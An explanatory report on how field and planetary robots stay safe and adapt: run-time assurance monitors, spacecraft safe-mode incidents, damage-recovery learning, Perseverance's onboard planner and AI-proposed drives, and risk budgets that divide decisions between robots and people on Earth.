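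A robot that balances on two legs must constantly correct its posture to stay upright. If its centre of mass is a metre above its feet and it leans by 1 degree, it will lean by about 11 degrees one second after its motors stop correcting. International machine-safety rules distinguish between an emergency stop that cuts power immediately and one that first brings the machine to a controlled halt. Cutting power immediately suits an arm bolted to the floor, but it makes a humanoid fall, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. A humanoid could crouch or kneel before its power goes off, but only if its motors and computer still work.

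ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. A separate standard for robots that must actively keep their balance, ISO 25785-1, was still in draft that year.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Run-time assurance lets a robot use a controller that engineers do not fully trust. A monitor switches control to a simpler, trusted controller if the robot is about to cross a safety limit. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s.

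Many times a second, the monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the robot to safety if the robot carried out the advanced controller's command for one more cycle. If the backup could, the monitor lets the command through without having to judge whether the command is good. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still get the robot to safety.

In mathematical terms, let R be the set of states from which the backup can reach safety. The monitor allows a command u in state x only if

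f(x, u, w) is in R for every w in W

where f gives the robot's next state and W contains all the disturbances that the engineers have allowed for, such as gusts or slips.

Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and the backup are safe. This makes the method attractive for learned controllers, since nobody has to predict what a neural network will do. However, the method does not ensure that the network performs its task well. For example, the monitor would not intervene if a rover kept driving in circles on firm ground. A weak backup also makes R smaller, so the monitor intervenes more often.

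For a wheeled robot, the simplest backup is to brake. The robot can stop in time if

v²/(2a) + v·t ≤ d

where v is its speed, a is its braking, t is its reaction time and d is how far ahead its sensors can detect an obstacle. The first term is the distance it covers while braking, and the second is the distance it covers before the brakes act.

At 2 metres per second, with a half-second delay before braking at 1 m/s², the robot needs 1 + 2 = 3 metres to stop. On loose ground, where it can brake at only 0.4 m/s², it needs 1 + 5 = 6 metres. Suppose the sensors reach 5 metres and the monitor always uses the first braking figure. On loose ground, the monitor will allow 2 metres per second because it calculates a stopping distance of 3 metres. If a rock comes into view at 5 metres, the robot will hit it at about 0.9 metres per second.

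Nothing in this example has malfunctioned. The engineers could even have a valid mathematical proof that the robot will never hit a visible obstacle, as long as it can brake at 1 m/s². The monitor relies on the same assumption, which is false on loose ground. The formula also assumes level ground. On Earth, a downhill slope of just over 2 degrees would cancel braking of 0.4 m/s², and the robot would not stop.

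### Making the monitor less dependent on the ground

Engineers can choose a cautious value for the braking. Rearranging the formula gives the highest safe speed:

v = a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With 5 metres of sensing, the robot's top speed is 2.7 metres per second if it can brake at 1 m/s², 1.8 if it can brake at 0.4 m/s² and 0.95 if it can brake at 0.1 m/s². Protecting against loose ground therefore lowers the top speed by a third everywhere, including on firm ground. The limit still depends on someone choosing a worst case, and the real ground may be worse.

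The robot could instead estimate its grip as it drives. If it brakes briefly at 0.4 m/s² without slipping, the ground at that spot provides at least enough grip for that braking. These tests let the robot go faster on firm ground, but they measure only ground it has already crossed. A sensible design would use the measured value up to a fixed maximum and slow the robot down before any visible change in the surface. The robot would still fail to slow down before loose ground that looks the same as firm ground.

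Another option is to give the robot several backups and let it continue as long as at least one would work. In the example, the robot has 4 metres left after its reaction time, which it covers in two seconds at full speed. If it can accelerate sideways at 0.4 m/s², it can move about 0.8 metres to the side in that time, enough to miss a narrow rock that it could not stop for. But steering and braking both depend on grip. If the ground allows only 0.1 m/s², the robot moves only 0.2 metres to the side, and both backups fail. A strong bumper might be more useful than a third manoeuvre, because it does not depend on grip.

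### Evidence from aircraft and the space station

The best field record for this kind of protection comes from piloted aircraft. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried an automatic system that prevents crashes into the ground. It repeatedly calculates an escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and climbs, and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. The system flies the manoeuvre if any further delay would make it too late to escape. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

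The untrusted controller in this case is a person, often one who has lost consciousness or become disoriented. The success still supports using a simple backup that acts at the last safe moment, but it depends on an accurate map, which a robot on an unexplored moon would not have.

In 2022 and 2023, learned software with similar safeguards flew an experimental F-16, the X-62A, on 21 test flights that included mock dogfights. The aircraft can disconnect experimental software that exceeds set limits and return control to a pilot on board. The programme's organisers said the pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. But 21 flights are too few to establish a low failure rate, and most robots have a much less capable backup than a pilot.

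In 2025 Somrita Banerjee, Abhishek Cauligi and Marco Pavone reported another test with an Astrobee robot on the International Space Station. A neural network proposed a path, and a conventional program then corrected it until it met the safety constraints. The network's proposals cut the number of correction steps by about half when the obstacles were like those in its training. The conventional program checks every path here, rather than waiting to take over as in Simplex, but in both designs it can override the learned part.

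The standards body ASTM International published F3269, its guidance on run-time assurance for aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard gives developers an accepted way to use functions too complex for ordinary certification. Neither the standard nor these flights establish what W should contain for a robot on unfamiliar soil.

### What protection costs

Safe mode takes up working time even when it works perfectly. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, used records of 240 safe-mode entries by 21 spacecraft. They fitted the times between entries with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of going t days without an entry is

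exp(−(t/228)^0.87)

An exponent of 1 would mean a constant rate. The lower value means a new entry is somewhat more likely soon after the last one, although combining data from trouble-free and troubled spacecraft would produce the same pattern. The curve gives an average of about 245 days between entries, and a similar curve gives an average recovery time of about 56 hours, so a spacecraft spends roughly 1% of its time in recovery.

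That is worth accepting if safe mode saves even a few spacecraft. If 1 in 100 of the 240 events would otherwise have been fatal, safe mode saved two or three of the 21 spacecraft. But some interruptions are much longer than average. In the model that best fits the recovery times, about 5% of them cluster around nine days, which could seriously delay a spacecraft whose electric engine has to run for weeks. The analysis also excludes repeated entries into safe mode in quick succession, which do happen. Pasadena Now's *JPL Engineers Restore NASA's Juno Spacecraft After Safe Mode Events at Jupiter* (2025) reports that Juno entered safe mode about an hour before its closest approach to Jupiter and again 45 minutes after it.

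Once Cassini reached Saturn, it needed three course corrections on every orbit, so long recoveries became unacceptable. The team added a response that switched to the main antenna an hour after safe mode began. This raised Cassini's transmission rate from 5 to 1,896 bits per second, so operators could diagnose faults much faster.

Some interruptions are false alarms. When the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter rebooted and entered safe mode for the fifth time, engineers identified a cosmic ray as one possible cause. According to JPL, the ray could have produced a false voltage reading for 9 microseconds, long enough to trigger the reboot. Real faults can also stop work for days. After fault protection interrupted one of Curiosity's activities in February 2015, JPL reported in *Testing to Diagnose Power Event in Mars Rover* (2015) that the team expected to keep the rover still for several days.

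Protection software can also endanger a healthy machine. In December 1998 the NASA probe NEAR began an engine burn to meet the asteroid Eros. The jolt of a normal engine start exceeded a safety limit that engineers had set too low, and the software aborted the burn. Hayden and Tumer report that the spacecraft then tumbled because the abort script was missing a command. Its thrusters fired thousands of times and wasted fuel. NEAR survived but entered orbit around Eros about a year late.

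The solar observatory SOHO was nearly lost in June 1998. Its emergency mode was supposed to turn it back towards the Sun. Smithsonian magazine's *When the Error Message Comes From 50 Million Miles Away* reports that one faulty set of commands left a necessary gyroscope switched off, and another gave the operators wrong readings from a second. The operators hurried to resume normal operations instead of studying the problem, and SOHO spun out of control and lost contact. They located it weeks later and needed months more to restore it to full operation.

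In January 2004, a fault in the rover Spirit's file system made its computer restart. The fault was still there afterwards, so the computer kept restarting. This prevented the rover from sleeping and drained its batteries until operators had it start up without using its flash memory.

Restarting works well for a passing fault but badly for a permanent one, and the software may not be able to distinguish them. Engineers can reduce the danger by limiting how many times the robot repeats a response before trying another. Cassini's command-loss routine could safely repeat forever because it tried a different combination of equipment each time.

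## Can a robot change its behaviour in the field and stay predictable?

A robot can change its behaviour in the field and stay fairly predictable if it only adjusts settings within tested ranges or chooses among tested actions. It becomes harder to predict when it works out new actions. But an accident such as the loss of a leg may make every tested action useless, leaving the robot stuck unless it can try something new.

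### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | What engineers can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a parameter | Lowering a slip limit from 40% to 30% | Behaviour across the allowed range |
| Choosing a prepared behaviour | Switching from rolling to sidewinding | Each behaviour, and the switches between them |
| Composing a behaviour by planning | Finding a route around a new obstacle | The planner's rules, and its results on sample problems |
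| Learning a new behaviour | Finding a way to walk on five legs | The learning method and the limits around it |

The first two kinds give engineers a finite list to test, though it can be long. Five settings with ten values each have 100,000 combinations. Ten prepared gaits need ten sets of tests, plus tests of the 90 possible switches from one gait to another, because a robot can fall during a switch.

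A planner that picks one of eight directions at each of 20 steps can produce about 10¹⁸ routes. Engineers can't test them all, but the robot can check each route it plans against its map before it moves. When a robot learns in the field, nobody can test the learned behaviour before deployment because it does not exist yet.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot whose software started with no description of how the parts of its body fitted together. The robot made a random movement and measured how its body tilted. The software then produced 15 models of the body that might explain the measurements, and searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the software used the result to improve the models.

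After 16 such movements, the software took the best model and used it in simulation to find a way of walking forwards. The researchers then removed part of one leg. The software repeated the process, identified the shortened leg and found a new gait.

This took far fewer physical movements than plain trial and error, which can need hundreds or thousands. The software also identified the body correctly more often when it chose informative movements than when it picked them at random. The models tended to be more accurate when they agreed with each other, but the correlation was moderate (0.43), so agreement was only a rough guide to accuracy.

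The real robot did not walk exactly as far as the best model predicted, probably in part because of friction. After the accident, the software could change only the sizes of the limbs in its model, so it could represent a broken leg but not a seized joint.

### Searching a stored map of gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that recovers from damage without diagnosing what is broken. Each of its gaits has 36 settings, each with 21 possible values, which makes about 4 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. The researchers reduced these to a map of gait types, defined by how much of the time each leg touches the ground. With five levels per leg, there are 15,625 possible types.

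A computer filled the map before the robot was damaged. It started with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly copied a stored gait, changed some settings at random and simulated the result for five seconds. It stored the new gait if it was the first of its type or if it was faster than the stored gait of that type, which it then replaced. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks, the map held roughly 13,000 gaits.

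When the real robot slows down, it tries the gait with the best predicted speed and measures the result. The software then corrects its predictions for similar gaits. After one test, the correction is approximately

new prediction for x = old prediction for x + s × (measured speed of y − predicted speed of y)

where y is the gait the robot tried and s is the similarity between the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose gait A should reach 0.30 metres per second but reaches only 0.04. Gait B, with a prediction of 0.28 and a similarity to A of 0.8, drops to about 0.07. Gait C, with a prediction of 0.25 and a similarity of 0.1, drops only to 0.22, so the robot tries C next. (The software also gives a small bonus to gaits whose speed is uncertain.) The search ends when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

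The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The damaged robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover. In 2 of 240 runs, the robot reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule, and the software used the best gait found so far.

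This method falls between choosing and learning. Engineers can simulate every gait in the map before launch, but they can't predict which one the robot will pick unless they know the damage. The method also needs a robot that can move in many ways, and a six-wheeled rover has far fewer options than a many-legged robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) notes that a later version relies on some of the intact robot's good gaits still working after damage, which is true mainly of complex robots such as those with many legs.

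The trials were not always safe. Cully and colleagues note that damage may make the robot flip over, and their software counts the resulting faulty distance readings as zero progress. A robot that flips over in the field may have no one nearby to pick it up, as it would in a laboratory.

### Controllers that adjust while moving

Newer controllers can adjust continuously instead of stopping to run trials. In rapid motor adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, one neural network learns to walk in simulation with access to the true friction and load. A second network learns to estimate their effect from the robot's recent movements, because a real robot has no direct access to those values. The team's four-legged robot crossed sand and mud without a failure, but it succeeded in only 70% of trials on the steps of a hiking trail and 80% on piles of cement and pebbles.

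In 2025, Bo Ai and colleagues trained a controller on about 1,000 simulated body designs, and it then worked on a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid that were not among them. The same year, Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal reported that their controller, LocoFormer, could handle unfamiliar legged and wheeled robots, changes in weight and failed motors. In the hardest cases, the robot fell first and the controller used those falls to do better on later attempts, which is of little use if the robot can't survive the first fall.

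*Autonomous Whole-body Loco-manipulation Using a Snake Robot* (2026) describes a snake robot that adjusts its gait and route under a changing load as it pushes an object towards a goal. This is harder for a snake robot than for a rover with an arm because the same body has to propel the robot and push the object.

Continuous adjustment makes a robot's individual commands harder to predict, because they depend on its recent history as well as its current sensor readings, but it can make the outcome more predictable. If a controller compensates for a weak motor, operators may not know how much current each joint will receive, but they can be more confident that the robot will walk in a straight line.

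### NEO and movement without sight

NEO, the autonomy software for JPL's snake robot EELS, mostly relies on prepared behaviours and planning. Thakker, Paton and colleagues describe its two layers in *EELS*. The upper layer uses cameras and a laser scanner to build a map and plan a path. The lower layer controls the robot using only body sensing. For example, it compares the current in each screw's motor with the current needed to turn the screw freely. If the motor draws much more, the screw is probably pushing against the ground.

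If the upper layer fails, the lower one can keep the robot moving. In field tests without its sensor head, EELS travelled between 1 and 5.6 metres on snow, ice and sand.

The team measured performance more closely on synthetic ice. In five runs without obstacles, the robot's average distance from its planned path was between 2 and 7 centimetres, and it needed no help. In four runs with obstacles, it reached the goal every time but needed help in two. The reasons it needed help included a controller bug, paths too close to obstacles and an obstacle on the map that did not exist.

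In a tenth run, the robot had to cross the obstacle field without correcting its path from outside sensing. It drifted off course, needed two interventions and then hit an obstacle. Thakker and colleagues say the design leads to a slight loss of performance "rather than unsafe behaviors" when outside sensing fails, but their own test shows this is too optimistic near obstacles.

These tests did not cover automatic switching between the two modes or automatic choice of gait. The robot had several prepared behaviours, but the tests did not show that it could select the right one.

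*To Boldly Go Where No Robots Have Gone Before – Part 4* (Thakker, Paton and colleagues, 2024) describes another part of NEO, an onboard version of the risk matrix. A risk matrix is a table in which engineers rate a danger by its likelihood and consequences. If EELS met a crater that its cameras had missed, the onboard matrix would favour a more stable shape, even if the screws could no longer drive the robot, because a delay is much less serious than a fall.

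The other part creates new gaits. Reinforcement learning first finds a movement in simulation, and the team then fits a simple curve to it. In a snake-like gait, for instance, the angle of joint n at time t can follow

A sin(ωₛn + ωₜt)

where A sets how sharply the body bends, ωₛ sets how many waves fit along it and ωₜ sets how fast they travel. Operators can understand and test these three numbers much more easily than the thousands or millions in a neural network. The curve may lose some of what the network learned, but it turns a learned behaviour into one that people can tune. Thakker and colleagues leave the combination of learning with mathematical safety limits to later work.

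### Moving blind and stopping to look

When a robot moves by body sensing alone, its position estimate becomes less certain as it goes. EELS can correct this by stopping and raising its head to scan the surroundings. *Risk-aware Integrated Task and Motion Planning for Versatile Snake Robots* (Jasour, Daddi and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that decides jointly where to move and when to scan. It schedules scans before the predicted risk of a collision gets too high.

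Suppose a robot's typical position error (one standard deviation) grows by 1 centimetre with each step, reaching 50 centimetres after 50 steps. If the errors follow a bell curve, the robot must then plan to stay 64 centimetres from a wall to keep the chance of a collision at 10%. In a gap that leaves only 32 centimetres on each side, it has to scan at least every 25 steps. It could also take a longer route through open ground and scan less often.

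Jasour and colleagues compared this planner with one that chooses the shortest path and then adds scans. They simulated 25 runs on each of three maps, with a 10% limit on the collision risk at each step. The times are averages for the successful runs.

| Simulated map | Joint planner | Path first, scans afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground with obstacles | 100%, 114 s | 72%, 279 s |
| Obstacles that form a trap | 100%, 113 s | 88%, 166 s |
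| Narrow passage | 84%, 196 s | 64%, 412 s |

The simulation probably overstates how much time the real robot would save. A simulated scan took 100 seconds, so the shortest journeys were about one scan plus 14 seconds of movement. That implies a speed of roughly 1 metre per second, whereas EELS moved at 1 to 8 centimetres per second in the field tests. A robot that slow spends more of its journey moving, so avoiding a scan saves a smaller share of the journey time.

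The simulator also used the planner's own assumptions about how position errors grow, so it tested the planning method but not whether those assumptions hold on real ice. To keep the calculation manageable, the planner assumes that each scan will find the robot exactly where the planner predicted. Jasour and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the safety guarantee and compensate by replanning after every scan. They have run the planner on EELS but have not measured its success rate there.

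The planner is still fairly predictable in that operators know which rule it follows and can change the risk limit, even though they can't predict its exact route. In the simulations, a lower limit made the robot more cautious.

### When adaptation makes a robot less predictable

Adaptation can make a robot more reliable but less predictable. The hillside robot fails on 10% of its runs, always on wet slopes, so operators can avoid nearly all failures by steering around those slopes. Suppose it learns a new way of walking that cuts its failures to 4%, but the remaining failures have no visible pattern. It is now more reliable on a random route, but operators can no longer steer around the failures, and the chance of completing 20 runs without one is only 44%.

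If the rock sample lies on a wet slope, the new gait is better, because the old one always failed there. The sensible compromise is to keep the old gait on dry ground and allow the new one only where the old one doesn't work. Operators then have to predict the new behaviour in fewer places, and the test record for the old gait still applies elsewhere.

A robot's record of safe runs with one gait loses much of its value if a new gait replaces the old one everywhere. The new gait moves the legs differently, so the earlier runs are little evidence of how it will behave, even if the same learning program produced both gaits.

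### Limits, small steps and rollback

Engineers can set fixed limits on tilt, speed or force that apply whatever the robot learns, but, as with backup controllers, a limit may be wrong for the ground the robot is on. Tight limits can also rule out the behaviour the robot needs. A robot with a missing leg may need to lean further than its designers allowed for an undamaged one.

Trying a new behaviour in small steps limits the damage if it fails, provided the robot can undo them. A snake robot that raises its head can usually lower it again, but a wheel that has broken through a crust cannot restore the crust by turning backwards. Curtis, Matheos and colleagues developed a planner that gathers information and avoids irreversible outcomes under uncertainty. But this requires the planner's model to represent an action as irreversible, or at least possibly so.

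Practising in simulation first takes few resources and puts no hardware at risk. It works well when the robot's own body has changed, because the robot can measure its joints and update the model, as Bongard's robot did. It works less well on unfamiliar ground, because the simulator may model the cause of the trouble incorrectly. The robot should therefore predict the result of its first real step and stop if the measured result is far from the prediction.

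Rollback means returning to the previous software if the new version does worse. It protects against a bad update, but it can't undo physical consequences, such as the robot having fallen into a hole. It also may not restore the old performance. The damaged six-legged robot, for example, would have gone back to about 0.04 metres per second if it had returned to its standard gait.

Operators also need to know what the robot has changed. If it picks one of 13,000 stored gaits, it can send Earth the gait's number in 14 bits, and engineers can run the same gait on a copy. If it retrains a neural network of a million 16-bit numbers, the full update is 16 million bits. Sending that would take about 28 hours at 160 bits per second, the rate the Jupiter probe Galileo reached with its small antenna. This is a practical reason to limit learning to a few settings, at least on distant missions.

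### Starting with easier tasks

In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, Ono and colleagues propose that a mission to an unvisited world begin with simple, low-risk tasks, such as taking pictures from orbit or landing and staying still. The spacecraft would use what it learns about the terrain to prepare for driving, drilling and eventually going below the surface. This resembles the sequence of missions to Mars, but a single spacecraft would have to adapt between stages, and engineers could not change its hardware after launch.

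The plan works only if each stage reveals the hazards of the next. A lander standing on a crust may not detect the powder underneath, because its feet do not press or scrape as hard as a turning wheel.

In a better early task, the robot would put more load on the ground than the next task requires, while it can still retreat. Before EELS climbs down a vent, for example, it could brace itself near the opening and push against the walls with twice the force it expects to need. If the ice holds, that is good evidence about that piece of wall but weaker evidence about the wall 50 metres further down, so the robot would have to repeat the test as it descends. Pushing too hard could also crack ice that would otherwise have held.

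### When one mistake can end the mission

Some robots have no safe place to practise. In the 1.5-metre descents on the Athabasca Glacier, people on ropes put the robot in position and could have retrieved it if it got stuck. Nobody could do that on Saturn's moon Enceladus, so trial and error there would often be reckless for a healthy robot.

The calculation changes once the robot is damaged. Suppose a damaged robot can return 15 more units of science if it stays as it is and 70 if it finds a good new gait. If the search takes eight trials and always succeeds when the robot survives, it is worthwhile on average as long as each trial has less than about a 17% chance of destroying the robot. If a healthy robot could raise its return from 100 units to 130 by finding a faster gait, the same eight trials would be worthwhile only if the risk of each were below about 3%. Operators should therefore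 allow riskier experiments after a serious failure than before one, though they would have to estimate the risk from few past trials.

The risks also depend on where the robot is. Gravity on Enceladus is so weak that a robot would take about four seconds to fall 1 metre, and would land as gently as after a 1-centimetre drop on Earth. EELS might have time there to catch itself after a slip that would wreck it on a glacier. Getting wedged in a narrowing vent would be just as serious as on Earth, and the jet could push the robot off its planned route.

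A lander in the last minute of its descent can't experiment, but it can adapt by measuring its engine's thrust and adjusting a setting, or by choosing between two landing programs that engineers have tested. If neither program suits the ground below, the lander has no time to learn another.

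## How much should a distant robot decide for itself?

A distant robot should make the decisions that depend on fresh measurements or cannot wait for Earth, within limits people set. People should keep the decisions that can wait and are hard to undo. NASA divides decisions roughly this way for its Mars rover Perseverance, although it has given the rover more freedom since the landing.

### A rover's working day

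Operators usually send a Mars rover one set of instructions a day, which they write while the rover sleeps. After waking, the rover warms its motors and instruments, takes measurements and perhaps drives. It then sends its data to Earth through an orbiter, and the operators use the data to write the next plan.

Perseverance uses more power when awake than it generates, so it sleeps between activities, as Chien explains in *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025). In NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), rover operator Mark Maimone says that the rover also has to park by mid-afternoon if it is driving towards the Sun, because of glare in its navigation cameras.

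On Friday 30 October 2026, the team of the older rover Curiosity planned three Martian days at once and kept the workload light so that the batteries could recharge before more drilling. In one new test in that plan, the rover copied data from an instrument to its main computer while transmitting to an orbiter (Free, 2026, *Curiosity Blog, Sols 5056-5062*). Overlapping two activities saves power because the rover is awake for less time, but people first have to check that each pair is safe to run together, and twenty activities would make 190 pairs.

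The table shows who makes the main decisions on Perseverance.

| Decision | Who makes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which rocks to study and sample | People | It takes scientific judgement, and the rover has few sample tubes |
| Waypoints for a drive | Usually people | Orbital pictures show ground beyond the view of the rover's cameras |
| The path between waypoints | Rover | Its cameras show rocks too small for orbital pictures |
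| When to nap, heat a motor or start an activity | Rover | Temperatures and durations vary from the forecast |
| Whether to stop for tilt or slip | Rover | A command from Earth would arrive too late |
| The limits on tilt, clearance and timing | People | They can run simulations and discuss the risks first |
| What to do after an unexplained fault | People | The cause may be one that no software covers |

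### What "90% autonomous" means

By Martian day 960 of each mission, Spirit had driven 23.6% of its distance autonomously, Opportunity 5.4%, Curiosity 6.1% and Perseverance 88.7%. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that Perseverance's share was about 90% by day 1,312. By 11 October 2026 (day 2,006), it had driven 45.22 kilometres, further than any other vehicle on another world. According to NASA JPL, its self-driving software had evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of that distance.

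NASA JPL also gives a figure of about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity, well below Spirit's 23.6%. If the 5% covers both rovers together, it depends mostly on Opportunity, which drove 45 of the pair's 53 kilometres. The combined share would be about 8% if both rovers had kept their day-960 shares to the end. It could be 5% if they drove themselves less often later on.

Much of Perseverance's lead comes from speed. At their average self-driving speeds, Curiosity takes almost nine hours to cover 100 metres and Perseverance takes about 65 minutes. Curiosity's drivers therefore had a strong reason to plan the path themselves, even if they trusted the software. Perseverance also makes long drives between sampling sites, where self-driving is most useful.

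The 90% refers only to the path between waypoints. People still choose the destination and usually the waypoints, which they typically place no more than 100 metres apart, so the rover makes far fewer than 90% of its own decisions.

### A schedule that changes during the day

Before October 2023, operators gave Perseverance's activities fixed start times based on cautious forecasts, so the rover was often awake but idle. The mission switched to the onboard planner on 5 October 2023, and the planner's developers report that idle time has fallen significantly since then (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*).

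The planner builds a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends much earlier or later than expected. It also revises the schedule every hour while the rover is awake. Between revisions, a simpler program can start an activity early if the previous one finishes early, or late if the previous one overruns.

The planner schedules activities one at a time and never moves one it has already placed. It can therefore miss a better schedule, but it needs less computing time. Operators who know the order can also predict which activities will get the best times.

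Every activity has a permitted range of start times. The planner must also ensure there is enough energy and that each mechanism is warm enough to move safely. For example, operators used to heat the SHERLOC instrument early in case the day was cold, so it often ran warmer than ideal for science. The planner can start the heating later on a warm day and take the measurement as soon as the instrument is ready.

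NASA JPL introduced this freedom in two releases. In the first, activities could run longer or shorter and start early or late, but they stayed in the same order. The second could also add optional activities when time and energy were left over.

The engineers gave up some efficiency to keep the planner simple. According to Chien, they had a model that predicted how long each rescheduling would take. Using it would have let the rover switch to a new schedule sooner, but they left it out because the gain did not justify the extra software and testing.

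By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days and had revised the schedule about 16 times a day. An informal analysis of more than 300 of those days found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the planned activities. Chien considers it more valuable that the rover needs fewer days just for recharging. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* (2026) gives a later estimate that science productivity rose by more than 10%.

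These percentages measure work done, so they do not directly give the hours or energy saved. They also come mainly from people who built or run the system. A stronger test would run old plans on a simulated rover with and without the planner, under the same weather and delays. Still, in almost two years no fault forced the team to go back to fixed timing, which is good evidence that the planner is dependable in its current use.

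### Working without an exact timetable

Operators no longer know exactly when each activity will happen, so they set cutoffs to protect important deadlines. Suppose a drive must start by 13:00 to finish before the afternoon glare, and the rover has to take pictures first. Operators can have the rover stop taking pictures at 12:50, leaving ten minutes to put the camera away. They then know that the pictures cannot delay the drive, though they may get fewer pictures if the camera is slow.

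They can also use extra energy to gain certainty. If a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the planning software on Earth adds a helper activity that begins 20 minutes earlier. This wakes and warms the rover in time, but it may prove unnecessary.

Before the team relied on this way of working, operators tried the planner's basic functions on Mars three times between May and July 2023, and more than 150 staff completed a training course.

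### Two drives with waypoints from a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints chosen by Anthropic's Claude, a vision-language model, which is software that interprets pictures and text. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the model worked from the same images and data that human planners use.

The model ran entirely on Earth. It used orbital pictures and slope data to identify rocks, steep slopes and boulder fields, then proposed a route. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* reports that it joined segments of about 10 metres, reviewed and changed its own waypoints, and wrote the plan in the rover's command language.

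Engineers then ran the commands on JPL's virtual copy of the rover and made a few manual changes. NASA says the route was created "without the input of human route planners", which is true of the model's first proposal but not entirely true of the commands sent to Mars.

On Mars, the rover's own navigation software took over. It built a map of the ground from the rover's pictures and compared possible paths towards each waypoint. The language model did not help choose the path and could not have reacted to a rock that appeared only in the new pictures.

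The drives covered 456 metres and show that a language model can produce a usable route and valid commands for at least some Martian ground, but they provide very little evidence about how often it would fail. With two successes in two drives, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 78%. Counting the roughly 46 segments separately would give a bound of about 6%, but the segments shared the same region, map data and model, so they were not independent tests.

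The two successes also reflect the whole process, since engineers may have corrected a poor waypoint or the rover may have steered around a hazard that the model missed. To judge the model itself, researchers could give it and experienced planners the same maps of ground that a rover has already crossed. Reviewers who did not know whether the model or a planner had drawn each route could then count the hazards on it. The maps should include known traps, such as the ripple that caught Opportunity.

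Engineers estimate that the method would halve route-planning time, according to R&D World. That would help the operators but would not make the rover better able to act alone. In October 2026, Verma wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team was still exploring generative software to propose routes for longer drives.

### Planning with a budget for failure

People can also delegate a decision by setting the highest risk the robot may take. The planner then looks for the route that

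minimises driving time, subject to P(failure) ≤ Δ

where Δ is the limit. Suppose one route takes two hours with a 0.2% risk of losing the rover, another takes three hours with a 0.04% risk, and a third takes five hours with a 0.01% risk. With a limit of 0.05%, the planner should choose the three-hour route.

Operators need a way to derive this limit from the risk they accept for a whole campaign. If pᵢ is the risk of drive i, then

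P(at least one failure in 20 drives) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀

This is the union bound. It holds even if the drives are not independent, because overlap between the risks can only make their sum too high. A total risk budget of 1% therefore allows 0.05% for each of 20 drives. If the drives are independent, the exact total is 0.995%, so the sum overstates the risk only slightly.

The drives don't need equal shares of the risk budget. If 18 drives cross easy ground with a risk of 0.01% each, they use 0.18 percentage points of the 1% budget, leaving 0.41% for each of the two hard drives. Operators can't reset the budget after each safe drive, because allowing a 1% risk on each of 20 independent drives would bring the total risk to about 18%.

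The limit is only as good as the terrain model that produces each figure. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong about the whole region because a thin crust covers loose powder, and that each drive there really has a 2% risk. Over 20 drives, the rover would then have a 33% chance of getting stuck for good. The overall risk is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 33% ≈ 2.6%

Every plan would meet its 0.05% limit according to the model, yet the campaign would exceed its budget by more than two and a half times. Calculating each route more precisely with the same model would not help.

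Checking the model against measurements during the drives would reduce the risk. If unexpected slip on the first drive always revealed the crust, and the rover then waited for operators to replan, the overall risk would fall to about 1.05%, not counting later drives on the new plan. A risk limit should therefore come with a rule for stopping when measurements do not match the model. The rule cannot help if the rover falls through the crust before there is any other sign of trouble.

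### When waiting for Earth is worthwhile

Letting a distant robot steer itself can save a lot of time on difficult ground. Perseverance drove 759 metres through a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. Much of the distance beyond a direct route came from going around rocks that the orbital pictures had not shown. In NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, team member Del Sesto says that the crossing took six days of driving and estimates that Curiosity, which never drove there, would have needed about 12 days more.

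A simple comparison shows which decisions should wait. Let r be the robot's chance of choosing wrongly, h the chance that people on Earth would, L the loss from a wrong choice and W the cost of waiting. Asking Earth is worthwhile when

(r − h) × L > W

Suppose the robot is wrong 2% of the time, people are wrong 0.5% of the time, and waiting for their decision takes one day. Waiting is worthwhile only if a wrong choice would lose more than 67 days. The robot should therefore choose its own way around a boulder if the worst result is a two-day detour. It should ask before a move that could end a mission with 1,000 days left, because the one-day wait would save 15 days on average.

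The answer changes for a lander whose battery lasts only 20 days. Even a mistake that ends the mission can lose at most 20 days, so asking saves 0.3 days on average but takes one. By this measure, the lander should decide for itself even when a mistake could end the mission. But days are a poor measure if the mission has one main goal, such as analysing a single sample. A day's wait might then matter very little, as long as enough battery remained to finish the analysis.

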